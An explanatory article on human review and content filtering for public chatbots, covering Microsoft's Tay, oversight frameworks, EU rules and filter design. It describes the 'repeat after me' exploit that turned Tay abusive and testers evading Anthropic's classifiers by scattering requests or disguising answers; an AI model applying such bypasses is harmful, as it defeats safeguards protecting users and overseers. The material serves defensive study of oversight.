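# Human review and content filtering as safeguards for public chatbots that learn from their users

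## How public chatbots learn from users, and what can go wrong

A public chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language with anyone who opens an app, a website or a social media account. The best-known ones in 2026, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which compose a reply piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. The company that offers a chatbot, called its operator, has little control over who uses it. Most users want help with ordinary things such as a letter or a recipe. Some are children, some are in distress, and a few try to make the chatbot produce vile or dangerous content. Operators' main safeguards are automatic filters that check messages and people who review conversations.

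What a user types can affect the system through two loops. The reply loop, from the user's message to the system's answer, takes seconds. The learning loop, in which conversations, ratings or stored memories change how the system behaves later, may take a moment or many months. A failure in the reply loop harms the people who see that reply, while a failure in the learning loop can affect users who wrote nothing hostile and don't know that anyone else did.

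### How a system changes through use

A deployed chatbot can change through use in several ways. The most direct is live updating, in which the program immediately reuses what people write in its conversations. Periodic retraining is slower, because the operator first collects conversations and users' ratings of replies, then trains the next version of the model on them. OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts slightly as the model processes text. The weights reflect patterns and do not store copies of the sentences. An operator therefore cannot simply find and delete something unwanted that the model has learned, and has to train the model further or go back to an earlier version.

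The large services retrained on users' conversations in 2026. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, that it trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. It does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic introduced a similar setting for its consumer plans in August 2025, announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and now stores the chats of users who agree for five years instead of 30 days. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic had previously trained on such data only if users had switched the setting on. Google's privacy notice, as reproduced by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, says that chats do not train Google's models when the "Keep Activity"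 setting is off, unless the user sends feedback. A user's ratings can therefore be used for training even when their ordinary chats are not.

King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six US developers of frontier models and found that all six appear to train on users' chats. A privacy policy sets out what a company may do, so an outsider cannot tell from it which conversations went into a given model.

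Memory, by contrast, changes the system for one person without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT can draw on details a user has asked it to remember and on the user's past chats. Depending on the plan and region, it can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. A background process called "dreaming" picks out useful information from the chat history. OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, put factual recall at 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Google's privacy pages for Gemini also list settings for a memory summary and for the use of past chats. One user's memories may still affect the model everyone uses, because OpenAI says in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it may use them to improve its models unless the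 user turns this off. It also warns that deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

People can influence a chatbot without using it, because operators also train on public posts. OpenAI uses public forums, blogs and posts, which it filters for hate speech, adult content and spam before training.

Live updating of a shared model is the hardest of these routes to safeguard. OpenAI describes a slower process, in which it retains data from conversations, takes steps to reduce the personal information in it, and then trains on it. Staff can use the time before training to inspect the data and discard some of it. The standard warning against training without this delay dates from ten years ago.

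### Tay, March 2016

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to Microsoft, Tay used every route just listed. The company had mined public data to build it and hired improvisational comedians to help write its material, CIO reported in *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. Microsoft promised on Tay's web page, according to a copy a user posted on Product Hunt, that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft might also build a simple profile of each user and keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that whatever the bot learned would "inform future products".

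Microsoft had prepared for abuse before it launched Tay. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which cited the company's filters, user studies and stress tests. The tests had involved only a small subset of users, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016). Microsoft also had reason for confidence because 40 million people in China were using a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, without trouble.

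Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog with a timeline compiled from Twitter and the anonymous message board 4chan, dates the first 4chan thread about Tay to 11:00 on the bot's launch day. The blog argues that for nearly six hours, people there baited Tay more or less at random and got little more than laughs. At about 16:50, one user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Within five minutes, someone had posted instructions on the board.

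Tay stopped tweeting shortly after midnight, some sixteen hours after launch. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including some that praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or abused named individuals. Microsoft began deleting the worst of them on Thursday morning and kept the bot offline. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test and had to withdraw it again.

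Microsoft's explanation for Tay's behavior changed over the week. On Thursday it said in an emailed statement, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". By Friday Microsoft attributed the problem to a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability. It said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which it took full responsibility. The Next Web noted at the time that Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was.

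The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, from a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had asked it to repeat. CNNMoney reported this too, and added that other users had coaxed the bot into agreeing with hateful remarks. It also inferred that Microsoft had not filtered what Tay learned afterwards as it had filtered the original data. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company could check it.

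It is much less clear whether Tay learned anything lasting from its attackers. The blog *Exploring Possibility Space* first claimed that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come out again in later conversations. It soon withdrew the claim because it could find no example, and it acknowledged having no access to the code. However, Tay also gave some replies that no one had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's answer tied him to Hitler and totalitarianism. The Verge read this as a sign that some of the abuse was "sinking in". *Exploring Possibility Space* thought it looked like an ordinary malfunction of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text, in which case the fault existed before the trolls arrived. *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, in Popular Science, held that Tay itself had generated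 some of the most offensive tweets, which is compatible with either reading.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought "learning" was the wrong word. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described a statistical process of recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words, run by a system that had no idea what it was saying. The idea that Tay learned persisted, even in scholarly work. The abstract of *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how users saw the bot, describes Tay as "learning from interactions with Twitter users".

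Microsoft never disclosed how much or how quickly users' messages shaped Tay's later replies, or whether the repeat function was a rule a developer had left in place. The right safeguard depends on how Tay learned. If Tay only echoed users, the fault lay in the reply loop, and a filter on outgoing tweets would have stopped much of the damage. If Tay learned from users' messages, deleting tweets did not fix the cause, and Microsoft would have needed to screen incoming messages and be able to restore an earlier version. The public evidence suggests that the worst tweets were echoes, but it does not settle the rest.

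A chatbot can go wrong in the second way. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a comment from a hobbyist whose bot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He used his logs to trace the problem to one particularly vitriolic person. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and months later it was much better but still made occasional racist remarks. This is a single anecdote about a small program, but it shows how little hostile input may be enough to corrupt a bot that learns as it talks to people, and how useful it is to keep logs.

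### Where a person can stand

Hammond listed human moderation among the obvious repairs to Tay. Human moderation can mean three different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. In after-the-fact review, a person examines past conversations.

Chatbot replies are rarely approved in advance, and Tay's volume shows why. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in sixteen hours, or about 100 a minute. If a moderator needed ten seconds for each, Microsoft would have needed 17 people approving tweets without a pause for one experimental bot. Microsoft instead reviewed tweets after the fact, deleting some on Thursday morning. It also took the account offline, as a person on the loop can do, but by then screenshots had spread widely.

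The large services also send replies before any person has seen them. OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to read users' content for specific purposes, such as investigating abuse, handling legal matters or improving its models. Google uses human reviewers to help protect users and the public, even when a user has turned the activity setting off. Periodic retraining leaves more time for review because nobody is waiting for an answer, so a person can approve a batch of training data or a new version of the model before it reaches the public. At any of these stages, reviewers can protect users only if they have enough time, information and authority to act.

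### What a filter catches and what it misses

A content filter is an automated check on messages or replies that can block, replace or flag them. The simplest kind looks for listed words. Others use a classifier, a model that gives a message or conversation a score for belonging to a forbidden category, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter acts on anything that scores above it.

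Suppose a filter checks 1,000 conversations, 20 of which are harmful. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the filter catches (18 of 20, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful (18 of 67, or about 27%). So even with high recall and a low false positive rate, nearly three quarters of the conversations the filter sends to reviewers are harmless.

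Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of conversations that are harmful. If only 2 of the 1,000 conversations had been harmful, the same filter would have flagged about 50 harmless ones along with them, and precision would have fallen below 4%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a filter that flagged nothing would classify 980 of the 1,000 conversations in the table correctly.

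These measures also apply only to the kind of traffic on which a filter was measured. Microsoft tested Tay on a small group of users, then opened it to a crowd that included people working together to break it. The base rate of harmful messages jumped, and Microsoft could learn little from its tests about how the filters would handle phrases nobody had tried. Filters also change over time. Anthropic told users that the chats they share would help it detect harmful content more accurately and make it less likely to flag harmless conversations, which amounts to a promise that learning from users will improve recall and reduce false positives. Hostile users can write some of those chats, so an operator has to screen the chats before training on them.

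Designers of safeguards for a chatbot that learns from its users have to decide what it may say now and how it may change as it learns.

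## Deciding what oversight must be able to do

A company that promises human oversight of its chatbot may mean a moderator who reads yesterday's conversations, an engineer who can shut the service down, or a manager who signs a quarterly report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

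Oversight has to be deliberate under this definition. Many Twitter users noticed that Tay had gone wrong, but they were not overseeing it, because nobody had given them the job and they had no means of stopping the bot. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They had high-risk uses such as medicine in mind, but it also fits a public chatbot fairly well.

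### Layers and aims

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch the system as it runs and stop or change individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns over days or weeks, then retrain the system or change how people use it. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects one AI-drafted report, a developer notices the tool's accuracy drifting and retrains it, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining. One person can hold several of these roles, and someone who finds a problem too big for their own layer can pass it to another.

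A chatbot's replies go out before its staff can read them, so most of the staff's useful work is on the system as a whole, such as noticing that a filter keeps missing a certain kind of threat.

Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, such as when a staff member joins a chat with a distressed user. Error detection means finding a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means overriding bad outputs and leaving good ones alone, well enough that people and machine together do better than either alone.

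Whether a team has reached synergy depends on what one counts. In the earlier worked example, the filter missed two of 20 harmful conversations and flagged 49 harmless ones, making 51 mistakes. Suppose a reviewer then correctly releases 40 of the flagged harmless conversations but wrongly releases six harmful ones. The total falls to 17 mistakes, but eight harmful conversations now get through instead of two. An operator that judges oversight by reduced harm, as the definition requires, might well prefer the filter alone.

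The framework has been tested only lightly. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template for documenting oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template helped them see that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. They did not measure whether the template reduced harm, and none of their cases was a public chatbot.

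### What the overseer needs

A person can hold the title of overseer and still be unable to prevent anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective only if they have the power to affect outcomes, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. People don't have it if their choices only seem to make a difference, as when they press a broken stop button. A chatbot moderator lacks causal power if she can mark a reply as dangerous but the mark goes into a spreadsheet that no engineer opens, so the bot keeps giving the same reply.

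The second condition, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, is that the overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Suppose a filter sends a moderator the message "I have the tablets ready" without the forty messages that came before it. The moderator cannot tell whether the writer is preparing for a holiday or for suicide.

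Self-control means being able to settle on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A moderator in the ninth hour of a night shift may have all the controls and context she needs and still click "no action" out of habit. Even rested reviewers make errors, and an operator can measure how often.

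An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist supervisor of a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of color highly. Ordinary incentives can have a similar but milder effect. A moderator paid by the number of cases he closes has a reason to rush, and a product manager whose bonus depends on time spent chatting is a poor judge of whether the bot keeps lonely users talking too long.

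Some measures help with one condition and harm another. If staff have to write a report each time they overrule the system, they may take more care, but they may also stop overruling it when they cannot easily explain why. Sterz and colleagues do not say how much power or knowledge is enough, because they think this depends on the context. Their conditions describe the overseer, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its result. A moderator could meet all four conditions and still prevent very little harm because the filter rarely sends her the right cases, so an operator needs to check both the conditions and the result.

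### Preventing harm and correcting it afterwards

The word "oversight" often covers two different jobs. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for technical and operational measures that act before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for management and policy work or review after the fact. Oversight mostly detects failures, corrects them or gives people reasons to avoid them next time. It can also be preventive, as when testers attack a system before launch, but their findings help only if someone then changes the system. Manheim and Homewood therefore argue that preventive oversight always depends on control.

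In these terms, a filter that blocks a reply is a control, and the person who reads the blocked replies the next morning provides oversight. A moderator who stops a live conversation is harder to place. Gaube and colleagues would call the moderator a real-time overseer, while Manheim and Homewood would say that oversight had triggered a control. Manheim and Homewood accept that the boundary is partly a management decision. For example, a factory's quality inspector may count as part of the production line or as someone who oversees it from outside. They ask only that the company record what each method is for and how it is supposed to work.

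People cannot prevent a harm that arrives faster than they can understand it and react. Drivers don't supervise a car's fuel injection; engineers build the limits into the device. The limits on a chatbot's replies have to be automatic for the same reason. Manheim and Homewood add that automatic limits are enough without people only if designers can specify in advance every situation in which the limits should apply. Designers can do that for fuel injection but not for open-ended conversation with strangers, so chatbots need both filters and people who look for what the filters miss.

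Review after the fact works best when the damage can be reversed. Banks, for example, sometimes miss a fraudulent payment but catch it in time to reverse it. For a chatbot, this kind of review protects what the model learns better than it protects the users who see its replies, because the operator can discard poisoned training data or return to an earlier version of the model but cannot undo the harm to someone who has already read an abusive reply.

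Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for cases in which no better one exists: multiply the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Take the 20 harmful conversations again. The filter passes 18 of them to reviewers, so coverage is 90%. Suppose the reviewers recognise 80% of those and act in time on half of the ones they recognise. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36,

and oversight helps in about seven of the 20 cases. A perfect filter would raise this only to eight. If the reviewers acted in time on every case they recognised, the figure would rise to 14. The two researchers admit that the measurement of oversight is still rudimentary, and the product hides differences in severity, but even a rough calculation like this can show an operator where to spend its money.

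### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can itself cause harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world on governments' use of algorithms. Many accept algorithmic decisions about people's lives on condition that a person oversees the algorithm. That condition protects people only if the overseer can recognize and correct the algorithm's mistakes.

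Green then argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do this. They often accept a system's mistakes and sometimes override its correct outputs. Training and confidence scores have helped in some studies and not in others. Sterz and colleagues agree that the results are mixed but point to cases where operators caught a machine's errors. They also describe a method in which the system decides alone when only one answer is plausible and otherwise gives a person a shortlist. For certain tasks, people who chose from the shortlist did better. Sterz and colleagues conclude that critics should settle what effective oversight is before dismissing it. This is a fair answer to the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it doesn't help an operator that has never checked whether its own reviewers can.

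Green also argues that if overseers cannot do the job, requiring oversight gives everyone a false sense of security and makes flawed tools look legitimate. He cites *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consult a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The court relied partly on the judges' discretion to disregard the score, but that discretion did not make the score more accurate or less secret. This step in Green's argument is weaker than the one before it, because an overseer who catches a third of the errors still prevents some harm. The appearance of legitimacy also does damage only where the agency would otherwise have dropped or repaired the tool, which is usually hard to know.

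Green's last step concerns blame. When a system fails, the easiest person to accuse is the one who should have caught the error, so the company that sold the system and the agency that chose it can both escape blame. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and the police chief later faulted the investigative work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) see the same danger for people who use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They call these users "moral crumple zones", an existing term taken from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. They point out that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. A chatbot's operator puts users in a similar position when it tells them to check every answer themselves.

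Sterz and colleagues' account implies that such blame is often mistaken as well as unfair. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Effective oversight requires the same three conditions, plus fitting intentions. On this view, moderators who have no authority and too little information are not responsible for what goes wrong, and the operator remains responsible for having set up the job that way.

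Green would replace the simple requirement with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence for any form of human oversight it proposed. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process. Green therefore accepts human overseers where evidence supports them. Gaube and colleagues also cite his warning about an illusion of control, and their systemic and compliance layers partly meet his proposal. The main disagreement is about how much to expect from a person who checks individual decisions.

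His proposal is harder to apply to a private chatbot, which usually launches without any public vote. But his doubts about overseers still apply. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises his comments to the Financial Times about Google's Gmail spam protection, where he observed that the human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A company can still follow the other half of his advice and test its reviewers before it relies on them.

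### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Sterz and colleagues, who worked from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

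- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Sterz and colleagues find that most of their conditions have a counterpart in this list. For example, overriding and stopping require causal power, and monitoring requires knowledge. The list barely covers overseers' intentions and omits the need to understand the system's inputs. The second omission would be a serious gap for a public chatbot, because hostile users attack it through its inputs.

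The EU AI Act also allows for the limits of human oversight. The recital explaining Article 14, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls where appropriate for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which are controls in Manheim and Homewood's sense. It also says that overseers need the competence, training and authority for their role. For biometric identification, Article 14 itself requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

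None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028.

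General conversation is not one of these fields, so a chatbot that answers everyday questions does not seem to be high-risk, and Article 14 would not bind its operator. An employer that used the same chatbot to screen job applicants would probably come under the high-risk rules, because the classification depends on what the chatbot is used for.

Other duties do apply to general chatbots. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act's transparency obligations, which include making sure people know they are dealing with a machine, have applied since 2 August 2026. From 2 December 2026 the Act will also ban systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Some jurisdictions have separate laws on how chatbots must respond to users in crisis.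 An operator of a general chatbot therefore has to decide for itself how much human oversight to provide, and Article 14 is a useful checklist even where it isn't legally binding.

### A specification for an advice chatbot

Suppose a city offers residents a chatbot that answers questions about housing, debt and health services at any hour. It holds 10,000 conversations a day, and the city retrains it every month on those conversations and on users' ratings. Before launch, the city writes down what oversight must do about each of four hazards. All the figures are invented.

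| Hazard | Who sees it | How soon | What they can do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, such as a false deadline for appealing an eviction | A housing adviser, who reads 200 of the day's 400 answers about deadlines | Within 24 hours | Correct the source text, switch off the topic, write to the residents affected | An error stays live for more than a day or returns after correction |
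| A resident at risk of suicide | A classifier, then a trained duty worker | Classifier before the reply goes out; worker within five minutes | Classifier adds helpline details; worker takes over the chat or seeks emergency help | The worker opens a case late, or a later check finds one that the classifier missed |
| A hostile user draws out abusive or dangerous text | A filter on replies, then an engineer on call | Filter before the reply goes out; engineer within 15 minutes of an alert | Filter blocks the reply; engineer suspends the account or takes the bot offline | Forbidden text reaches a user, or the same method works after the engineer has seen it |
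| Organised users skew the data for retraining | A data reviewer | Before each monthly retraining | Discard data, refuse to release the new version, restore the old one | A version goes live without the reviewer's approval, or the city cannot restore the old one within an hour |

The time limits depend on how quickly each harm occurs. If a resident is given a wrong deadline, the city may have a week or more to warn her, so a person can do the checking. Abusive text harms people as soon as they read it, so a filter has to block it beforehand. If the filter misses it, the engineer can only prevent later cases.

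Writing the specification this way can expose a promise that the city cannot keep. Suppose the adviser reads 200 of the day's 10,000 conversations, picked at random, and ten of the 10,000 contain the false deadline. She has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and would have to read about 2,600 conversations to be 95% sure of finding one that day. If the city instead draws her 200 from the 400 answers about deadlines, she does the same amount of work but reads half of the answers that could contain the error, so her chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand.

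Keeping a duty worker available to respond within five minutes is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so the city needs more than four full-time employees to keep one person on duty, even before holidays and illness. The worker also needs to see the entire conversation and have clear authority to interrupt it. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself become a target. For example, an attacker might send a flood of false emergencies to keep the worker busy, so the engineer on call should also see an alert when the number of crisis cases jumps.

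With a month between retraining rounds, the data reviewer has enough time but may face pressure from colleagues who want the new version out. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who must both choose the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness. The city can reduce the pressure by having the reviewer report to someone with no stake in the release date. It should also make one person responsible for each hazard, given what happened with the two overseers in the hiring example.

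Because the operator is a public body, it can do as Green asks and publish the specification with its reviewers' test results, then put both to a city council vote before launch. Manheim and Homewood would add the assumptions behind each safeguard and a date for reviewing them, because a change of use can make a safeguard worthless without anyone noticing. Their example is a self-driving car that begins to carry children, although its safety plan assumes that a passenger can take the wheel. If the city later lets its chatbot decide who qualifies for housing benefit, the adviser's daily sample will no longer be enough, and from December 2027 Article 14 would probably apply.

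## Building the content filters

The city's specification relies on automatic filters for the two hazards that leave no time for a person to act first. Engineers who build these filters decide what to compare a message with, how much of the conversation to check and what the chatbot does when a filter is triggered. Some filters need almost no computing, while the most flexible can need as much as the chatbot itself.

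### Blocklists and known material

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words, phrases or patterns that software looks for in every message. The search is almost instant, anyone on the staff can read the list, and a moderator can add an entry within minutes of an incident. Operators detect known illegal images in a similar way, using a program that reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, and looks up the code in a list. Some kinds of hash barely change when someone crops or resizes the image.

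Neither method can recognise anything new. A blocklist misses insults made of ordinary words and flags harmless messages that contain a listed one. For example, a filter that looks for "kill" would flag a resident's message asking the city's chatbot how to report a neighbour's threat to kill her dog. Blocklists work best for text that rarely varies, such as the web address of a known scam.

### Trained moderation classifiers

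A moderation classifier learns from many examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, so it can recognise a threat that contains no listed word. It often gives separate scores for categories such as hate, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI and Google offer their classifiers as online services. Others, including Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are open models that operators can download and run themselves.

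Developers usually compare these models by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The invented filter described earlier, with 90% recall and 27% precision, would score 41 out of 100.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small open classifier that checks chatbots' replies. It scores 83.6 on average across six English test sets, level with Qwen3Guard models five to ten times its size. A single Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can check 64 replies at once, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word).

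Results varied widely around this average. The classifier missed 30% of the harmful replies on one test set and flagged 27% of the harmless ones on another. The developers also built some of the training data from the classifier's mistakes on these six test sets. They kept the test items out of the training data, but the score probably still overstates the classifier's performance.

A trained classifier wrongly flags innocent words less often than a blocklist does, but it still makes this mistake. Lenin and colleagues found that a classifier could still flag "crack" when it meant a pastry, "coke" when it meant a drink, and the phrase "kill the lights". A trained classifier also applies its developers' definitions of harm, so an operator with different rules usually has to retrain it.

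### Language models that apply a written policy

Some newer filters are language models that take the operator's rules as text and judge each conversation against them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. *SafePyramid* (2026) shows that the model receives the policy and the conversation through separate channels, which helps keep it from treating a user's words as instructions. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with a default set of rules that an operator can replace each time the model runs.

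A policy can be specific. *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces one that forbids medical advice without a disclaimer but allows general educational information. The city could write a rule against stating a court deadline without telling the resident to confirm it, and start using the rule the same afternoon without collecting training examples.

Written instructions can also describe distinctions that are hard to reduce to a category. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that checks chats with an AI therapist for suicide risk. The instructions tell the model to distinguish general distress from suicidal thoughts, and warn that people at risk may express such thoughts indirectly or deny them.

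Careful filtering can make a chatbot slower and more expensive to run. *LPG* (2026) describes the conflict between checking a message carefully against every rule and answering quickly. It has the model work out the user's intent, pick out the few relevant rules and check only those. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every conversation with a model as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service.

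A larger, more expensive model doesn't always make a better filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared small classifiers that Anthropic had trained for one subject, chemical weapons, with a larger Claude model that was given instructions or examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. The larger model had no special training for the task, but most operators' models wouldn't have any either.

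### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model produces at each layer when it processes a token. The computer normally discards them once the model has used them. Probes take very little compute, but only someone who runs the chatbot's model can use them.

The version in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, another Anthropic study, calculates the following after each token t:

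pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, and W is a list of weights, one for each activation, that the probe learns in training. Wᵀψₜ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds b, a constant it also learns. The function σ converts the total, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. So pₜ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful, based on the conversation up to that token.

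A single odd token can produce a very high score, so the researchers train the probe on averages. If zₜ stands for the total before σ converts it, the average over a sliding window of 16 tokens is

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16.

Suppose that, in an essay about the Second World War, the word "bomb" scores 6 and each of the 15 tokens before it scores −2. The 6 alone would mean a probability of 99.8%, but the average over all 16 tokens is −1.5, or 18%, so a filter with a 50% threshold would let the essay continue. A reply that gave real instructions would keep scoring high, and the average would rise within a few words.

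In live use, the system instead keeps an exponential moving average of the scores. After each token, it blends the new score with the previous average, so recent tokens count most and the system stores only one number.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion calculations, roughly 20,000 times as many. On recorded attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

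An operator that rents its chatbot from another company usually cannot see the model's activations, so it cannot add its own probe. An operator that runs the model itself has to train a new probe when it changes models. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

### Where a filter sits

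An input filter checks the user's message before the chatbot answers. If it blocks the message, the operator saves the cost of generating a reply. The filter cannot catch harm that first appears in the reply, as when an ordinary question about pesticide poisoning leads to an answer that goes on to explain how to make the poison.

A filter on the output can catch harmful replies, but chatbots usually show their replies as they write them, so a check at the end comes after the user has read the text. Holding each reply back until the check is complete makes every user wait. Many systems therefore check during generation and cut the reply off as soon as the filter's score for harmful content is high enough.

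A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so a filter that fires early interrupts legitimate answers, while one that waits lets some dangerous text through. Lenin and colleagues stop a reply when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.975 on one token or 0.70 on two in a row. They rejected rules that need a long run of high scores because such rules cannot fire on an answer of only a word or two. Cunningham and colleagues handle short texts in training by averaging over whatever tokens there are.

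The 2025 Anthropic system used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the reply, and neither had access to the other's text. Later testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the chatbot disguise its answer. An exchange classifier fixes much of this weakness because it checks the reply together with the prompt. For example, the reply "Yes, take them all at once" is harmless if the user asked about returning library books but dangerous if the user asked about sleeping tablets, and a filter that checks only the reply cannot distinguish the two cases.

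In Anthropic's tests, the exchange classifier more than halved the rate of serious breaches per attempt, although the comparison is based on only 15 breaches. It also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model checked every reply.

A filter that sees the prompt as well as the reply may judge the prompt and ignore the reply. It would then flag a chatbot's refusal as unsafe because the request was dangerous. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and the first version of their classifier got only 13.9% of the pairs right. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that is given separate instructions for judging the user's last message and the chatbot's last reply, so that each gets its own verdict.

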